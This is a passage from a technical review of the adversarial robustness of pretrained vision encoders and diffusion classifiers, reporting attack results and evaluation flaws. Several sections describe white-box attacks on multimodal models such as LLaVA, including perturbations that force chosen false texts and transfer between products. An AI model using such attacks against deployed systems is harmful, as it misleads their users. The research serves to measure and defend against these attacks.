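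Risse and colleagues also found that the ranking of small networks trained on CIFAR-10 changed with the perturbation budget. At 1/255, a network with standard adversarial training had 62% accuracy, and one trained to minimise a guaranteed bound on its worst-case loss had 57%. The second network was ahead at 4/255, by 43% to 32%, and further ahead at 8/255, by 27% to 8%. They also proved that for any two separate sets of budgets, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more accurate at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Of the 22 recent conference papers on robustness that they checked, 12 reported results at only one budget.

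The ranking of pretrained encoders can also change with perturbation size. Huang and colleagues report that, under PGD, MoCo v3 scores slightly higher than PeCo at 0.5/255 (32.1% vs. 31.2%) but slightly lower at 1/255 (11.9% vs. 13.1%).

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed robustness curves, which avoid the choice of a single budget, and Liu and colleagues used them in their survey. The median minimum perturbation is also a useful single number, where an image's minimum perturbation is the smallest change that fools the model. If the median is 0.3/255 for one encoder and 0.6/255 for another, an attacker needs twice the budget to fool the second on half the images. Comparing two models only on images that both classify correctly prevents a difference in clean accuracy from being mistaken for a difference in robustness.

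Plotting accuracy against perturbation size would make unit errors easier to spot. Limiting the perturbation after normalisation instead of before stretches the whole curve sideways by a constant factor, and a real difference between two models is unlikely to have exactly that shape.

The main drawback is the computation required, since researchers have to run attacks at many budgets. The curve is still only an upper bound, so a weak attack will make all of it too high.

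### Measuring robustness without attacks

Some researchers try to avoid the choice of attack altogether. One approach estimates the distance to the decision boundary from a single gradient. For an ℓ∞ budget, the estimate for right class y and rival class j is

(z(y) − z(j)) / ‖∇z(y) − ∇z(j)‖₁,

where z is a class score and the denominator adds up the absolute values of the gradient difference over all the pixel values. The smallest result over all the rivals is the estimated minimum perturbation. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect, since the constant cancels. But the formula treats the scores as if they changed at a steady rate, so a model whose scores are flat near the image and steep a little further away will look too robust. CLEVER, a related method, samples gradients at many nearby points, but it can still miss a steep region.

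*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called structural gradient alignment. It maps how strongly each pixel of an image affects the model's loss, then outlines where values change sharply in both the image and this gradient map. The score is higher when the two sets of outlines coincide. The idea is that a robust model is sensitive to the edges of objects, while a fragile one is sensitive to scattered pixels largely unrelated to the content.

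The method needs one gradient per image and no labels. With ten images per model, it ranked 14 classifiers in 18 seconds, whereas AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test one large model on 1,000 images. Across 38 classifiers and vision-language models, its ordering of a pair of models matched the ordering from attacks 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to 85.4% when the researchers tuned the method on models whose order they already knew.

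The method puts about one pair of models in six in the wrong order, so it is good enough for a first screening but not for settling close comparisons. It also can't estimate the accuracy a model would keep at a given perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues compare only models tested on the same task with the same kind of attack, and they acknowledge that there is still no general theory linking alignment to robustness. The rankings they try to match come from PGD and AutoAttack, so the evidence for the method still depends on attacks.

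Comparing pretraining objectives is also difficult because an objective might change how gradients look without changing robustness to the same degree. Huang and colleagues plotted adversarial perturbations and found that the main object was visible in those for the supervised and MoCo v3 models, while those for MAE were spread much more evenly over the image. An alignment score would probably rank MAE low, which would be correct in their experiments, but nobody has shown that evenly spread gradients always mean a fragile model.

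### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The pretraining objective can't be separated completely from the rest of the recipe. MoCo v3 needs two distorted views of each image, for example, while MAE works with little distortion beyond masking. Huang and colleagues suggest that strong distortions are the reason for MoCo v3's small advantage in their tests. Most other differences are avoidable, and a fair comparison would keep these the same for every objective:

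- the architecture, model size, patch size and image resolution
- the pretraining images, the number of passes through them and, where the objectives allow it, the distortions
- the classifier and the fine-tuning recipe, with the same effort spent on tuning and separate results for frozen and fine-tuned encoders
- the budgets, which should apply to pixel values before normalisation and range from about 0.1/255 to 4/255
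- the test images and the attack, which should be AutoAttack or something equally strong
- the number of pretraining runs, which should be more than one so that researchers can tell a difference between objectives from a difference between runs

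## Encoders trained with text, tested zero-shot and inside multimodal models

Linear-probe results depend partly on how the researchers trained the probe. Zero-shot classification doesn't require training a probe because the vectors for the class descriptions act as a linear classifier. The attacker only has to change the image so that its vector is closer to the vector for a wrong class than to the vector for the right one.

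Most results for ordinary CLIP encoders come from papers that propose a more robust version and include the original as a baseline. The baseline results agree closely across papers when the attack is strong but differ when it is weak.

### Zero-shot CLIP under strong attacks

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attacked a base-size CLIP transformer on 14 datasets that include pets, cars and satellite images. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) attacked the large CLIP transformer on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) added two bigger encoders from OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP trained on public web images. The last two studies used only the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and running all four would give equal or lower scores. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

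| Study | Encoder and test images | Clean | Attack | Budget | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | CLIP base, 14 datasets | 62.0 | PGD, 10 steps | 1/255 | 3.1 |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | CLIP base, 14 datasets | 62.0 | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 0.05 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | CLIP large, 13 datasets | 73.1 | Two AutoAttack attacks | 2/255 | 0.0 |
| *Robustness in Both Domains* | CLIP large, ImageNet | 76.4 | Two AutoAttack attacks | 2/255 | 0.0 |
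| *Robustness in Both Domains* | OpenCLIP ViT-H, ImageNet | 77.2 | Two AutoAttack attacks | 2/255 | 0.0 |
| *Robustness in Both Domains* | OpenCLIP ViT-g, ImageNet | 77.8 | Two AutoAttack attacks | 2/255 | 0.0 |

Under attacks of size 2/255, the CLIP encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues tested kept 0.1% accuracy on sketches and 0.0% on every other dataset, so a few hard datasets don't explain the low average. On one dataset, the task is to tell whether a tissue image shows cancer, so random guessing would score 50%. CLIP scored 52% on the clean images and 0.0% under attack.

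*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that accuracy falls from 63.9% to 0.0% under both PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255, the usual perturbation budget for ImageNet models. Even an attack that doesn't use the labels reduces accuracy to 0.1% or less.

Making CLIP's text encoder more robust doesn't protect the model against image attacks. *Robustness in Both Domains* fine-tuned CLIP's text encoders to resist changes to single characters in a sentence. When these were paired with the ordinary image encoders, accuracy under image attacks stayed at 0.0% for all three sizes.

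CLIP has looked much more robust under weaker attacks. In *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023), ordinary CLIP did better under the single-step FGSM attack than XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained transformer. But the researchers also found that continuing the attack could switch CLIP's answer to a class the attacker chose.

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) measured an average accuracy of 17.38% under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, more than five times the figure in the table for nominally the same attack. The datasets or attack settings probably differed. AutoAttack, a stronger attack, reduced accuracy to 1.74%, so the PGD result greatly overstated robustness.

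*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a slightly higher average accuracy of 2.69% under AutoAttack over 15 datasets. About 70% of that average comes from STL-10 and Caltech-101, two datasets of easily distinguished objects, and accuracy under attack on ImageNet is 0.00%. The table doesn't state the attack budget.

Photographs with several objects are harder to attack because the attacker has to push several correct labels down the ranking at once. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested this on COCO with 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack. CLIP's mean average precision, which is high when the correct labels rank above the wrong ones, fell from 52.0 on clean images to 17.7 at 1/255, 6.7 at 2/255 and 3.8 at 4/255. A COCO image has about three correct labels out of 80, so a random ranking would score nearly 4. The extra difficulty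 therefore gives CLIP a little resistance at 1/255 but none at the usual budget of 4/255.

There is much less evidence on SigLIP. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) compared it with ordinary CLIP and four adversarially trained encoders, using an indirect score instead of accuracy. The adversarially trained encoders scored between 3.3 and 5.0 at the largest budget, while SigLIP scored between 0.08 and 0.35 across all budgets, about the same as ordinary CLIP. According to the study, SigLIP also differs from the CLIP encoders in size and training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sigmoid loss. The results do suggest that replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's is not enough to make an encoder robust.

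### One language model with four encoders

Zero-shot classification uses only the direction of a single vector per image. A multimodal model such as LLaVA, which connects CLIP to the language model Vicuna, receives a vector for every image patch and is affected by their lengths as well as their directions. So an encoder could in principle be more robust in one setting than the other.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) paired the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna with each of four encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a large transformer trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K. The attacks computed gradients through the whole system, from its output text back to the pixels. The researchers used FGSM, PGD and APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack. PGD and APGD each ran for 100 steps.

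The table shows results on 1,000 images per task at a budget of 8/255. The COCO columns give CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches the wording of human captions. Good captions can score above 100. The VQAv2 columns give the percentage of questions about images that the system answered correctly.

| Encoder | COCO clean | COCO FGSM | COCO PGD | COCO APGD | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 FGSM | VQAv2 PGD | VQAv2 APGD |
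|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 116.4 | 94.2 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 73.9 | 57.9 | 31.7 | 27.6 |
| SigLIP | 118.7 | 94.1 | 20.5 | 7.3 | 74.5 | 60.6 | 34.7 | 30.4 |
| DINOv2 | 104.8 | 81.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 64.8 | 46.2 | 25.2 | 22.5 |
| ImageNet labels | 101.6 | 69.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 68.4 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 20.8 |

CLIP and SigLIP score highest under FGSM, but in captioning most of their lead over DINOv2 already exists on clean images. CLIP is 11.5 points ahead of DINOv2 on clean COCO images and 12.4 ahead under FGSM. CLIP keeps 81% of its clean score and DINOv2 keeps 78%, while the encoder trained on ImageNet labels keeps only 68%.

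The other tasks don't all show the same pattern. On VQAv2, CLIP keeps a larger share of its clean score under attack than DINOv2 (78% vs. 71%). On TextVQA, where the questions are about writing in the image, DINOv2 keeps 77% and CLIP 60%. DINOv2's higher share there means little, because it answers only 10.4% of those questions correctly without an attack, compared with 37.1% for CLIP.

Under APGD, all four systems write nearly worthless captions, and the gap between CLIP and DINOv2 shrinks to about 4 points. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, the two encoders trained without captions both score 10.2%, slightly higher than SigLIP (9.5%) and CLIP (8.2%).

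#### How much of the remaining score is real?

Accuracies of 20% to 30% on VQAv2 probably reflect a weakness in the attack, even though they look better than the captioning scores. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran 100 steps of APGD against LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder and got 26.3% at 8/255, close to Bhagwatkar and colleagues' 27.6%. A stronger version of the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and the COCO score from 6.3 to 1.6.

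The stronger version attacks several reference answers instead of one, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed. VQAv2 accepts more than one answer, so an attack on a single answer may only move the system to another that also counts as correct. With a similar method, Schlarmann and colleagues reduced LLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy to 2.9% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255.

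Neither of these studies includes SigLIP or DINOv2, so it is unknown how the four encoders rank under the stronger attack. SigLIP leads CLIP under APGD by 1 point on COCO and about 3 on VQAv2, which is much smaller than the effect of switching attacks. SigLIP's encoder is also somewhat larger than CLIP's.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested the standard budget of 4/255, but those results look wrong. They report COCO scores under APGD of 87.1 for CLIP and 2.5 for DINOv2. But at the same budget, Malik and colleagues measured 12.9 for LLaVA with CLIP under APGD, and Schlarmann and colleagues measured 3.1 with their stronger attack.

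Other scores at 4/255 are suspicious. For a version of CLIP that takes larger images, PGD lowered the COCO score to 18.5 at 4/255 but only to 22.8 at 8/255, so the attack at 8/255 must have missed more damaging perturbations that the smaller budget allowed. With a 13-billion-parameter language model, the scores under FGSM at 4/255 are identical to the clean scores on all six tasks, and nearly all of its PGD and APGD scores match those of the 7-billion-parameter model. The results at 8/255 are safer to use, although the PGD anomaly affects them as well.

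#### The encoder or the language model?

An attack on the whole system might exploit the language model instead of the encoder, which would make the experiment a poor test of encoders. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that LLaVA with the larger-image CLIP had a COCO score of 12.5 under APGD at 8/255, but adding a random string to the start of the prompt raised the score to 94.6, apparently on the same altered images. If the attack had destroyed the encoder's information about the picture, no prompt could have recovered it, so the perturbation seems to have relied partly on how the language model responded to the original prompt.

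When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with their stronger version of APGD, changing the prompt brought only marginal gains for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. Adversarial images that still fool the model after the prompt changes have presumably damaged the image features themselves.

Transfer between systems is better evidence that the encoder is a weak point. Schlarmann and colleagues took images altered to fool LLaVA and gave them to OpenFlamingo, which uses the same CLIP encoder but a different language model and a different connection between the two. OpenFlamingo's COCO score dropped from 79.7 to 8.3. Images altered to fool OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 25.5. An attacker who knows which encoder a product uses may therefore be able to fool the product without access to its other components.

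An attacker can also choose what the model writes. Schlarmann and colleagues picked six texts, including a false warning that financial markets were crashing, and tried to make LLaVA produce each one for 25 ordinary photographs. With perturbations limited to 2/255 and 10,000 steps of APGD, they succeeded every time. The attack succeeded much less often with 500 steps, so a shorter test would have overstated the system's robustness.

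Adding a second encoder doesn't necessarily improve robustness. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built one system with both DINOv2 and CLIP and perturbed only DINOv2's copy of the image, leaving CLIP's clean. At 8/255, APGD reduced the COCO score from 113.8 to 6.0. With SigLIP as the second encoder, the score fell from 125.9 to 25.2. In a real product, both encoders would receive the same altered image, so the attacker would be limited to a single perturbation but could use it to disturb both sets of features.

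### Is web data the reason?

Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that CLIP and SigLIP did better because they trained on a wide range of images from the internet. This is plausible for weak attacks such as FGSM, which often overshoots and so may act partly like ordinary noise. An encoder trained on varied images might tolerate that noise better, which would also explain why most of the advantage disappears under APGD.

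The experiment can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the text, though. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text, which probably makes their features easier for a language model to use, with or without an attack. Their higher scores on clean images fit this explanation just as well.

Comparing the other two encoders partly tests the data explanation. DINOv2 trained on about ten times as many images as ImageNet-21K contains, so it should be the harder of the two to attack if broader data gave protection. Under PGD, it is 2.5 points ahead on VQAv2 but 2.3 points behind on COCO. This result doesn't support the data explanation, although this comparison also fails to isolate the effect of data because the two encoders have different objectives.

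Results from outside the experiment count against it. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), zero-shot CLIP was more vulnerable to common adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 than standard models with linear probes. In Goldblum and colleagues' survey, fine-tuned CLIP also did worse than self-supervised encoders trained only on ImageNet-1K. The OpenCLIP encoders, trained on billions of web images, have 0.0% accuracy at 2/255.

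Researchers could test the explanation properly by training the same architecture with the same objective on two datasets of equal size, one broad and one narrow, and attacking both encoders. The studies of unmodified CLIP and SigLIP don't do this.

Training on text also makes encoders vulnerable to misleading words in an image, a weakness that pixel budgets don't capture. An attacker can add the words with a pen and a sticky note, without computing any gradients. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* tested models on pictures with misleading words added, and CLIP's average accuracy was about 35 points lower than that of the standard models.

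### Captioning encoders

An encoder that learns by writing captions may be more or less robust than one that learns by matching captions to images. In their CapPa experiments, Tschannen and colleagues trained a nearly ideal pair of encoders for testing this, but they measured ordinary performance rather than adversarial robustness.

The researchers trained the captioning and contrastive models on the same billion English image-caption pairs from the web, going through the collection about nine times. Both models used the same image resolution and image encoder architecture. The captioning model has a text decoder instead of a text encoder, so the researchers gave the decoder half as many layers as the encoder to keep the amount of computation similar.

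The table compares the two at base and large size. The sizes and computing times are for the plain captioning model, Cap, which has the same architecture as CapPa. The accuracies are for CapPa on ImageNet, in per cent, with the image encoder frozen. Computing time is in hours on one of Google's TPU chips per billion training examples.

| | Captioning, base | Contrastive, base | Captioning, large | Contrastive, large |
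|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, including the text part | 192 million | 197 million | 570 million | 640 million |
| Computing cost | 454 | 444 | 1,570 | 1,596 |
| Linear classifier, ten images per class | 59.1 | 59.7 | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| Zero-shot, with a newly trained text encoder | 70.2 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| Small transformer trained on top | 81.3 | 81.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 |

This pair is useful because the two encoders' clean accuracies are within a point of each other, so a sizeable gap under attack would be hard to explain by anything other than the objective. In many of the comparisons between released models, the encoder that did better under attack also had higher clean accuracy.

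The remaining difference between the contrastive and captioning models in the table is batch size. The contrastive models processed 16,000 pairs at a time and the captioning models 8,000, so the captioning models received about twice as many weight updates. Tschannen and colleagues also trained a base contrastive model with batches of 8,000, which scored 58.5% with the ten-image linear classifier. Including it in a robustness test would show whether the number of updates affects robustness.

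The choice of classifier would need care. A captioning model can classify images zero-shot by computing how probable it finds each class name as a caption. Unlike CLIP, it must run its decoder for every class name on each new image. On ImageNet, a 100-step attack that considered all the classes would require scoring 100,000 class names per image. Researchers might use fewer steps or classes to save compute, and the captioning model would then look more robust because the attack was weaker. Giving both encoders a newly trained text encoder, as in the fourth row of the table, avoids this problem.

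Nobody appears to have published such a test, or any white-box attack on CapPa. The same seems to be true of three newer encoders:

- AIMv2, whose decoder predicts both image patches and captions. According to *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), its versions have between 307 million and 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 12 billion image-text pairs.
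- SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP.
- Perception Encoder, a family of encoders from Meta that relies mainly on contrastive image-text training.

AIMv2 and SigLIP 2 mix captioning with other losses, as do the older CoCa and BLIP, which combine it with contrastive training. Testing attacks on these models would be useful to anyone building a product with them, but it would reveal little about how captioning itself affects robustness. Tschannen and colleagues raise the same problem for clean performance, since the published experiments don't separate the contribution of each loss.

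LLaVA's results don't show how learning to caption affects an encoder's robustness either. Its language model learned to write captions from CLIP's features while the encoder stayed frozen, so this training can't have changed how the encoder responds to an attack. The collapse of LLaVA's captions is therefore evidence about CLIP's contrastive training.

Only limited conclusions can therefore be drawn about CapPa, but it probably would not keep substantial accuracy at 4/255. CLIP, which uses similar data and the same type of encoder, has essentially none at 1/255, and the other ordinary encoders with exact AutoAttack scores at that budget keep about 6% at most. The captioning loss also does not penalise an encoder for changing its output when a few pixels change slightly.

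The two objectives might well differ in robustness at budgets below 1/255. CapPa's features hold more of the detail needed to read text in images. It scored 62.2% on a test of this kind, compared with 56.5% for the base contrastive model. If dependence on fine detail is what makes MAE fragile, CapPa could be more fragile than CLIP. But captions rarely mention texture or noise, so the captioning loss, like BEiT's vocabulary, does little to make the encoder record them, which could make CapPa less fragile. Attacking a linear probe on each frozen encoder at several budgets from 0.1/255 upwards would take little compute and help determine which effect is larger.

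## Generative training and classification by likelihood

A classifier only has to learn what separates the classes in its training images, so it can rely on patterns that an attacker can easily alter. A model that generates images has to learn what whole images look like, and *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that this should make it harder to fool. Diffusion models also learn by removing noise from images, which might make them less sensitive to small pixel changes. But MAE also learns to reconstruct images, and it is one of the easier encoders to attack.

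A diffusion model can either provide features for a separate classifier or classify images itself, and its robustness may differ between the two.

### Diffusion features as an encoder

*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) builds classifiers on frozen diffusion models trained without labels. Each classifier adds random noise to the image, runs the diffusion model once, averages the activations of one block across the image, and feeds the result to a linear layer or a single attention layer. On ImageNet, the linear version had 61.9% accuracy on clean images and 46.3% under ten steps of PGD. The attention version had 74.3% and 39.0%.

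The CIFAR-10 results give reason to doubt these figures, which would be remarkable for an encoder with standard training. The table shows accuracy in per cent. A higher timestep means more added noise, and the last row is for an ordinary supervised transformer.

| Classifier | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Self-adjusting PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, linear, timestep 10 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 4.0 |
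| Diffusion, linear, timestep 30 | 77.0 | 77.4 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 5.0 |
| Diffusion, attention, timestep 90 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 39.4 | 44.4 | 56.0 |
| Supervised transformer | 97.9 | 52.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The only attack reported for ImageNet is ten-step PGD, which had no effect on the diffusion classifiers and left even the supervised transformer with 52% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced the linear classifiers to 5% or less. The attention classifier scored higher under AutoAttack than under self-adjusting PGD, which is one of AutoAttack's components, so at least one of the tests was flawed. Yagoda and colleagues also don't state the attack budget.

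The random noise is a likely cause, because each run draws new noise and a gradient computed for one draw may be a poor guide to the next. An attacker can compensate by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that this averaging substantially lowers the accuracy of Yagoda and colleagues' method.

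In a test on CIFAR-10 with the noise held fixed, a linear probe on diffusion features was more robust than a standard classifier at small perturbation budgets but less robust than an adversarially trained one.

The small advantage fits the frequency explanation of MAE's weakness. Huang, Chen and Lin found that diffusion features were less sensitive to high frequencies than those of a standard classifier, much like the features of an adversarially trained one. Predicting pixels therefore doesn't necessarily make a network depend on fine detail. The researchers suggest that noise in the training images causes this lower sensitivity, which is plausible because noise hides fine texture before it hides large shapes.

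### Choosing the label that best explains the image

A diffusion classifier needs a model that accepts a class label or a caption as an extra input. Chen and colleagues used a released CIFAR-10 model that takes class labels. It classifies an image x as follows:

1. Draw random noise n and mix it with the image at noise level t, giving xₜ = √αₜ x + σₜ n. As t rises, αₜ shrinks relative to σₜ and the image fades into the noise.
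2. For every label y, run the network to get its prediction n̂(xₜ, t, y) of the noise, and compute the squared error ‖n̂ − n‖².
3. Repeat this at each noise level and average the errors for each label, using a weight wₜ for each level.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

The method works because the right label narrows down what could lie beneath the noise. More formally, if all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the probability of label y proportional to p(x | y), the likelihood of the image given that label. Computing this likelihood is hard, but the training loss provides a lower bound:

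log p(x | y) ≥ −E[ wₜ ‖n̂(xₜ, t, y) − n‖² ] + C,

where E is the average over noise draws and noise levels, and C is a small constant. The classifier treats the bound as if it were exact.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images, the diffusion classifier had 93.55% clean accuracy and 35.94% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. An adversarially trained network had 70.90% accuracy under attack, about twice as high, but unlike the diffusion classifier, it had trained on attacked images. On 128 CIFAR-100 images, the diffusion classifier's accuracy under attack was 39.06%, compared with 0.00% for an ordinary network and 42.67% for an adversarially trained one.

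Chen and colleagues also derived a formula for an ideal diffusion model, which minimises its loss on the test images as well as the training images. The resulting classifier kept 100% accuracy under attack, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the classifier compares an attacked image with stored examples of each class, including the clean original.

### The cleaning step and the attacks on it

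The paper's best-known result, 75.67% at 8/255, comes from a version called the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), which cleans the image before the diffusion classifier labels it. Over five steps, RDC changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 in total to lower the model's noise-prediction error, which doesn't require a label.

This score depends on how well the attack handles the cleaning steps. Computing exact gradients through all five steps needed too much memory, so the researchers used an approximation called BPDA, which runs each step normally but computes gradients as if the step returned the image unchanged. With a single cleaning step, where they could compute exact gradients, accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under BPDA, a difference of two images. That is reassuring, but the approximation error could grow over five steps.

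*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found BPDA much less effective against diffusion-based cleaning than against simple filters, because diffusion-based cleaning alters even clean images more. BPDA may lose less effectiveness against RDC, because RDC's cleaning limits how much each pixel can change.

There is a precedent for overestimating this kind of defence. DiffPure, an earlier method, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier sees the image. Chen and colleagues lowered its measured accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53% by using exact gradients and a suitable step size. Other studies point to the same two problems, long computation and randomness:

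- *ADBM* (2024) notes that memory limits made the full gradient of DiffPure hard to compute, and found earlier tests insufficient.
- *DiffAttack* (2023) found defences with short diffusion processes vulnerable, because an attacker can compute their gradients more easily.
- *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) took the randomness out of the attacker's way and concluded that these defences mostly evade attacks instead of removing the perturbation.

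In tests reported in *TARO* (2026), a 2025 attack called DiffBreak reduced a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak makes low-frequency changes that look natural but aren't limited to the usual pixel budget, so this score isn't comparable with the others. All these attacks target defenses that clean an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, so they cast doubt on RDC's first step more than on the diffusion classifier that follows it.

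The plain diffusion classifier has no cleaning step, so AutoAttack can use its gradients directly. Chen and colleagues found that gradients from repeated runs pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.98, so randomness is unlikely to explain the classifier's robust accuracy of 35.94%. That figure is therefore more credible than RDC's 75.67%, although it is still an upper bound.

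### What the certificates guarantee

*DiffSmooth* (2023) defines a certificate as a minimum accuracy that holds for every perturbation within a given radius, whatever the attack. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) derives certificates for diffusion classifiers. The radius is an ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

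The plain diffusion classifier has a proven limit on how fast its class probabilities can change as the image changes. Dividing the gap between the two highest class probabilities by a constant based on this limit gives the certified radius. This radius can't exceed 0.39 and averaged only 0.156. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε moves the image a distance of ε√3072, so a radius of 0.156 covers changes of up to about 0.7/255 to every value.

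To certify larger radii, the researchers used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The radius is

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ],

where σ is the noise level, p₁ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For example, with σ = 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, the radius is about 0.58. The vote is a sample, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence instead of certainty.

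Smoothing requires a classifier that works on noisy images, so the researchers derived a version of the diffusion classifier that accepts them. The table shows the percentage of 512 test images per dataset that this version classified correctly with a guarantee. The per-pixel columns give the largest ℓ∞ budget that each radius fully covers.

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 | Per-pixel budget covered | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | Per-pixel budget covered |
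|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2 | 1.15/255 | 46.3 | 0.57/255 |
| 0.5 | 70.7 | 2.30/255 | 38.3 | 1.15/255 |
| 0.75 | 54.5 | 3.45/255 | 35.2 | 1.72/255 |
| 1.0 | 38.2 | 4.60/255 | 32.8 | 2.30/255 |

With a diffusion model that had only standard training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is guaranteed to be at least 38.2% under any attack within a perturbation radius of 4/255. The noise needed for this radius lowered clean accuracy to 77.3%.

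The guarantee weakens as images grow, because the same change per pixel adds up to a larger ℓ2 distance. At 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1.0 would cover a change of only about 0.66/255 per pixel. Even on CIFAR-10's small images, the usual budget of 8/255 corresponds to a radius of 1.74, well above those in the table.

The method also requires a lot of computation. The best CIFAR-10 results used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, 1,000 noise levels and ten labels, or 100 million runs of the network per image, though the paper states a billion.

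### Larger images and Stable Diffusion

Even without certification, the diffusion classifier is slow. Chen and colleagues measured 9.76 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one GPU, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. The time grows in proportion to the number of labels, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 100 times as long even if the images stayed small. A modified network that predicts the noise for all labels at once cut RDC's time from 9.86 to 1.43 seconds, but also lowered its accuracy under attack from 80.07% to 75.67%.

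Their largest-scale test used 256 images from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. At 4/255, RDC's accuracy was 58.40% and the best adversarially trained model's was 56.64%. With so few images, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers don't report the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy on this dataset, so the result depends on the cleaning step and on BPDA.

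*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) tested a much larger model, the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0, as a diffusion classifier on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. With an attack budget of 0.05, or almost 13/255, accuracy fell from 89.44% on clean images to 42.30% under PGD and 79.52% under AutoAttack. The paper calls the PGD test white-box, but the researchers made all the attacked images with a ResNet-50, so the scores measure how well attacks transfer from that model to Stable Diffusion.

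This would also explain why AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack, did less damage than PGD, since it was optimised against a different model. An attacker with Stable Diffusion's weights could do more damage. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also uses large text-to-image models, but it uses them to remove noise from images before another classifier labels them, so it doesn't test classification by likelihood either. As recently as 2026, Huang, Chen and Lin described the amount of computation diffusion classifiers need as a barrier to full evaluation on ImageNet.

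### Noisy image modelling

A controlled experiment with ordinary encoders separates the effect of learning to remove noise from the effect of removing it at test time. *Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the hidden patches in MAE's training with random noise across the whole image and trains the network to reconstruct the original, a method called noisy image modelling. The noise level varies between images, while the architecture and other settings stay the same.

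Developers normally discard MAE's decoder after pretraining. You et al. kept theirs to defend against attacks at test time. They add strong noise to the incoming image, remove it with the pretrained encoder and decoder, and pass the result to a classifier fine-tuned on images cleaned in this way. The noise is meant to overwhelm the attacker's much smaller changes so that the network removes both.

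The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent for base-size transformers at an attack budget of 4/255. The noise levels are standard deviations on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so the stronger noise is 35 times the attack budget.

| Pretraining | Cleaning at test time | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | None | 83.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Noisy images | None | 82.58 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
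| MAE | Hide 75% of patches and fill them in | 44.96 | 11.58 | 2.58 |
| Noisy images | Add and remove noise of 70 | 78.68 | 34.61 | 23.24 |
| Noisy images | Add and remove noise of 140 | 70.69 | 39.82 | 33.70 |

Learning to remove noise gave no robustness at this budget without the cleaning step. Adding that step raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 33.70%, about the same as the 34.56% that the researchers got by adversarially training a model pretrained with MAE. However, their adversarial training was short, and the best adversarially trained models reach about twice that accuracy.

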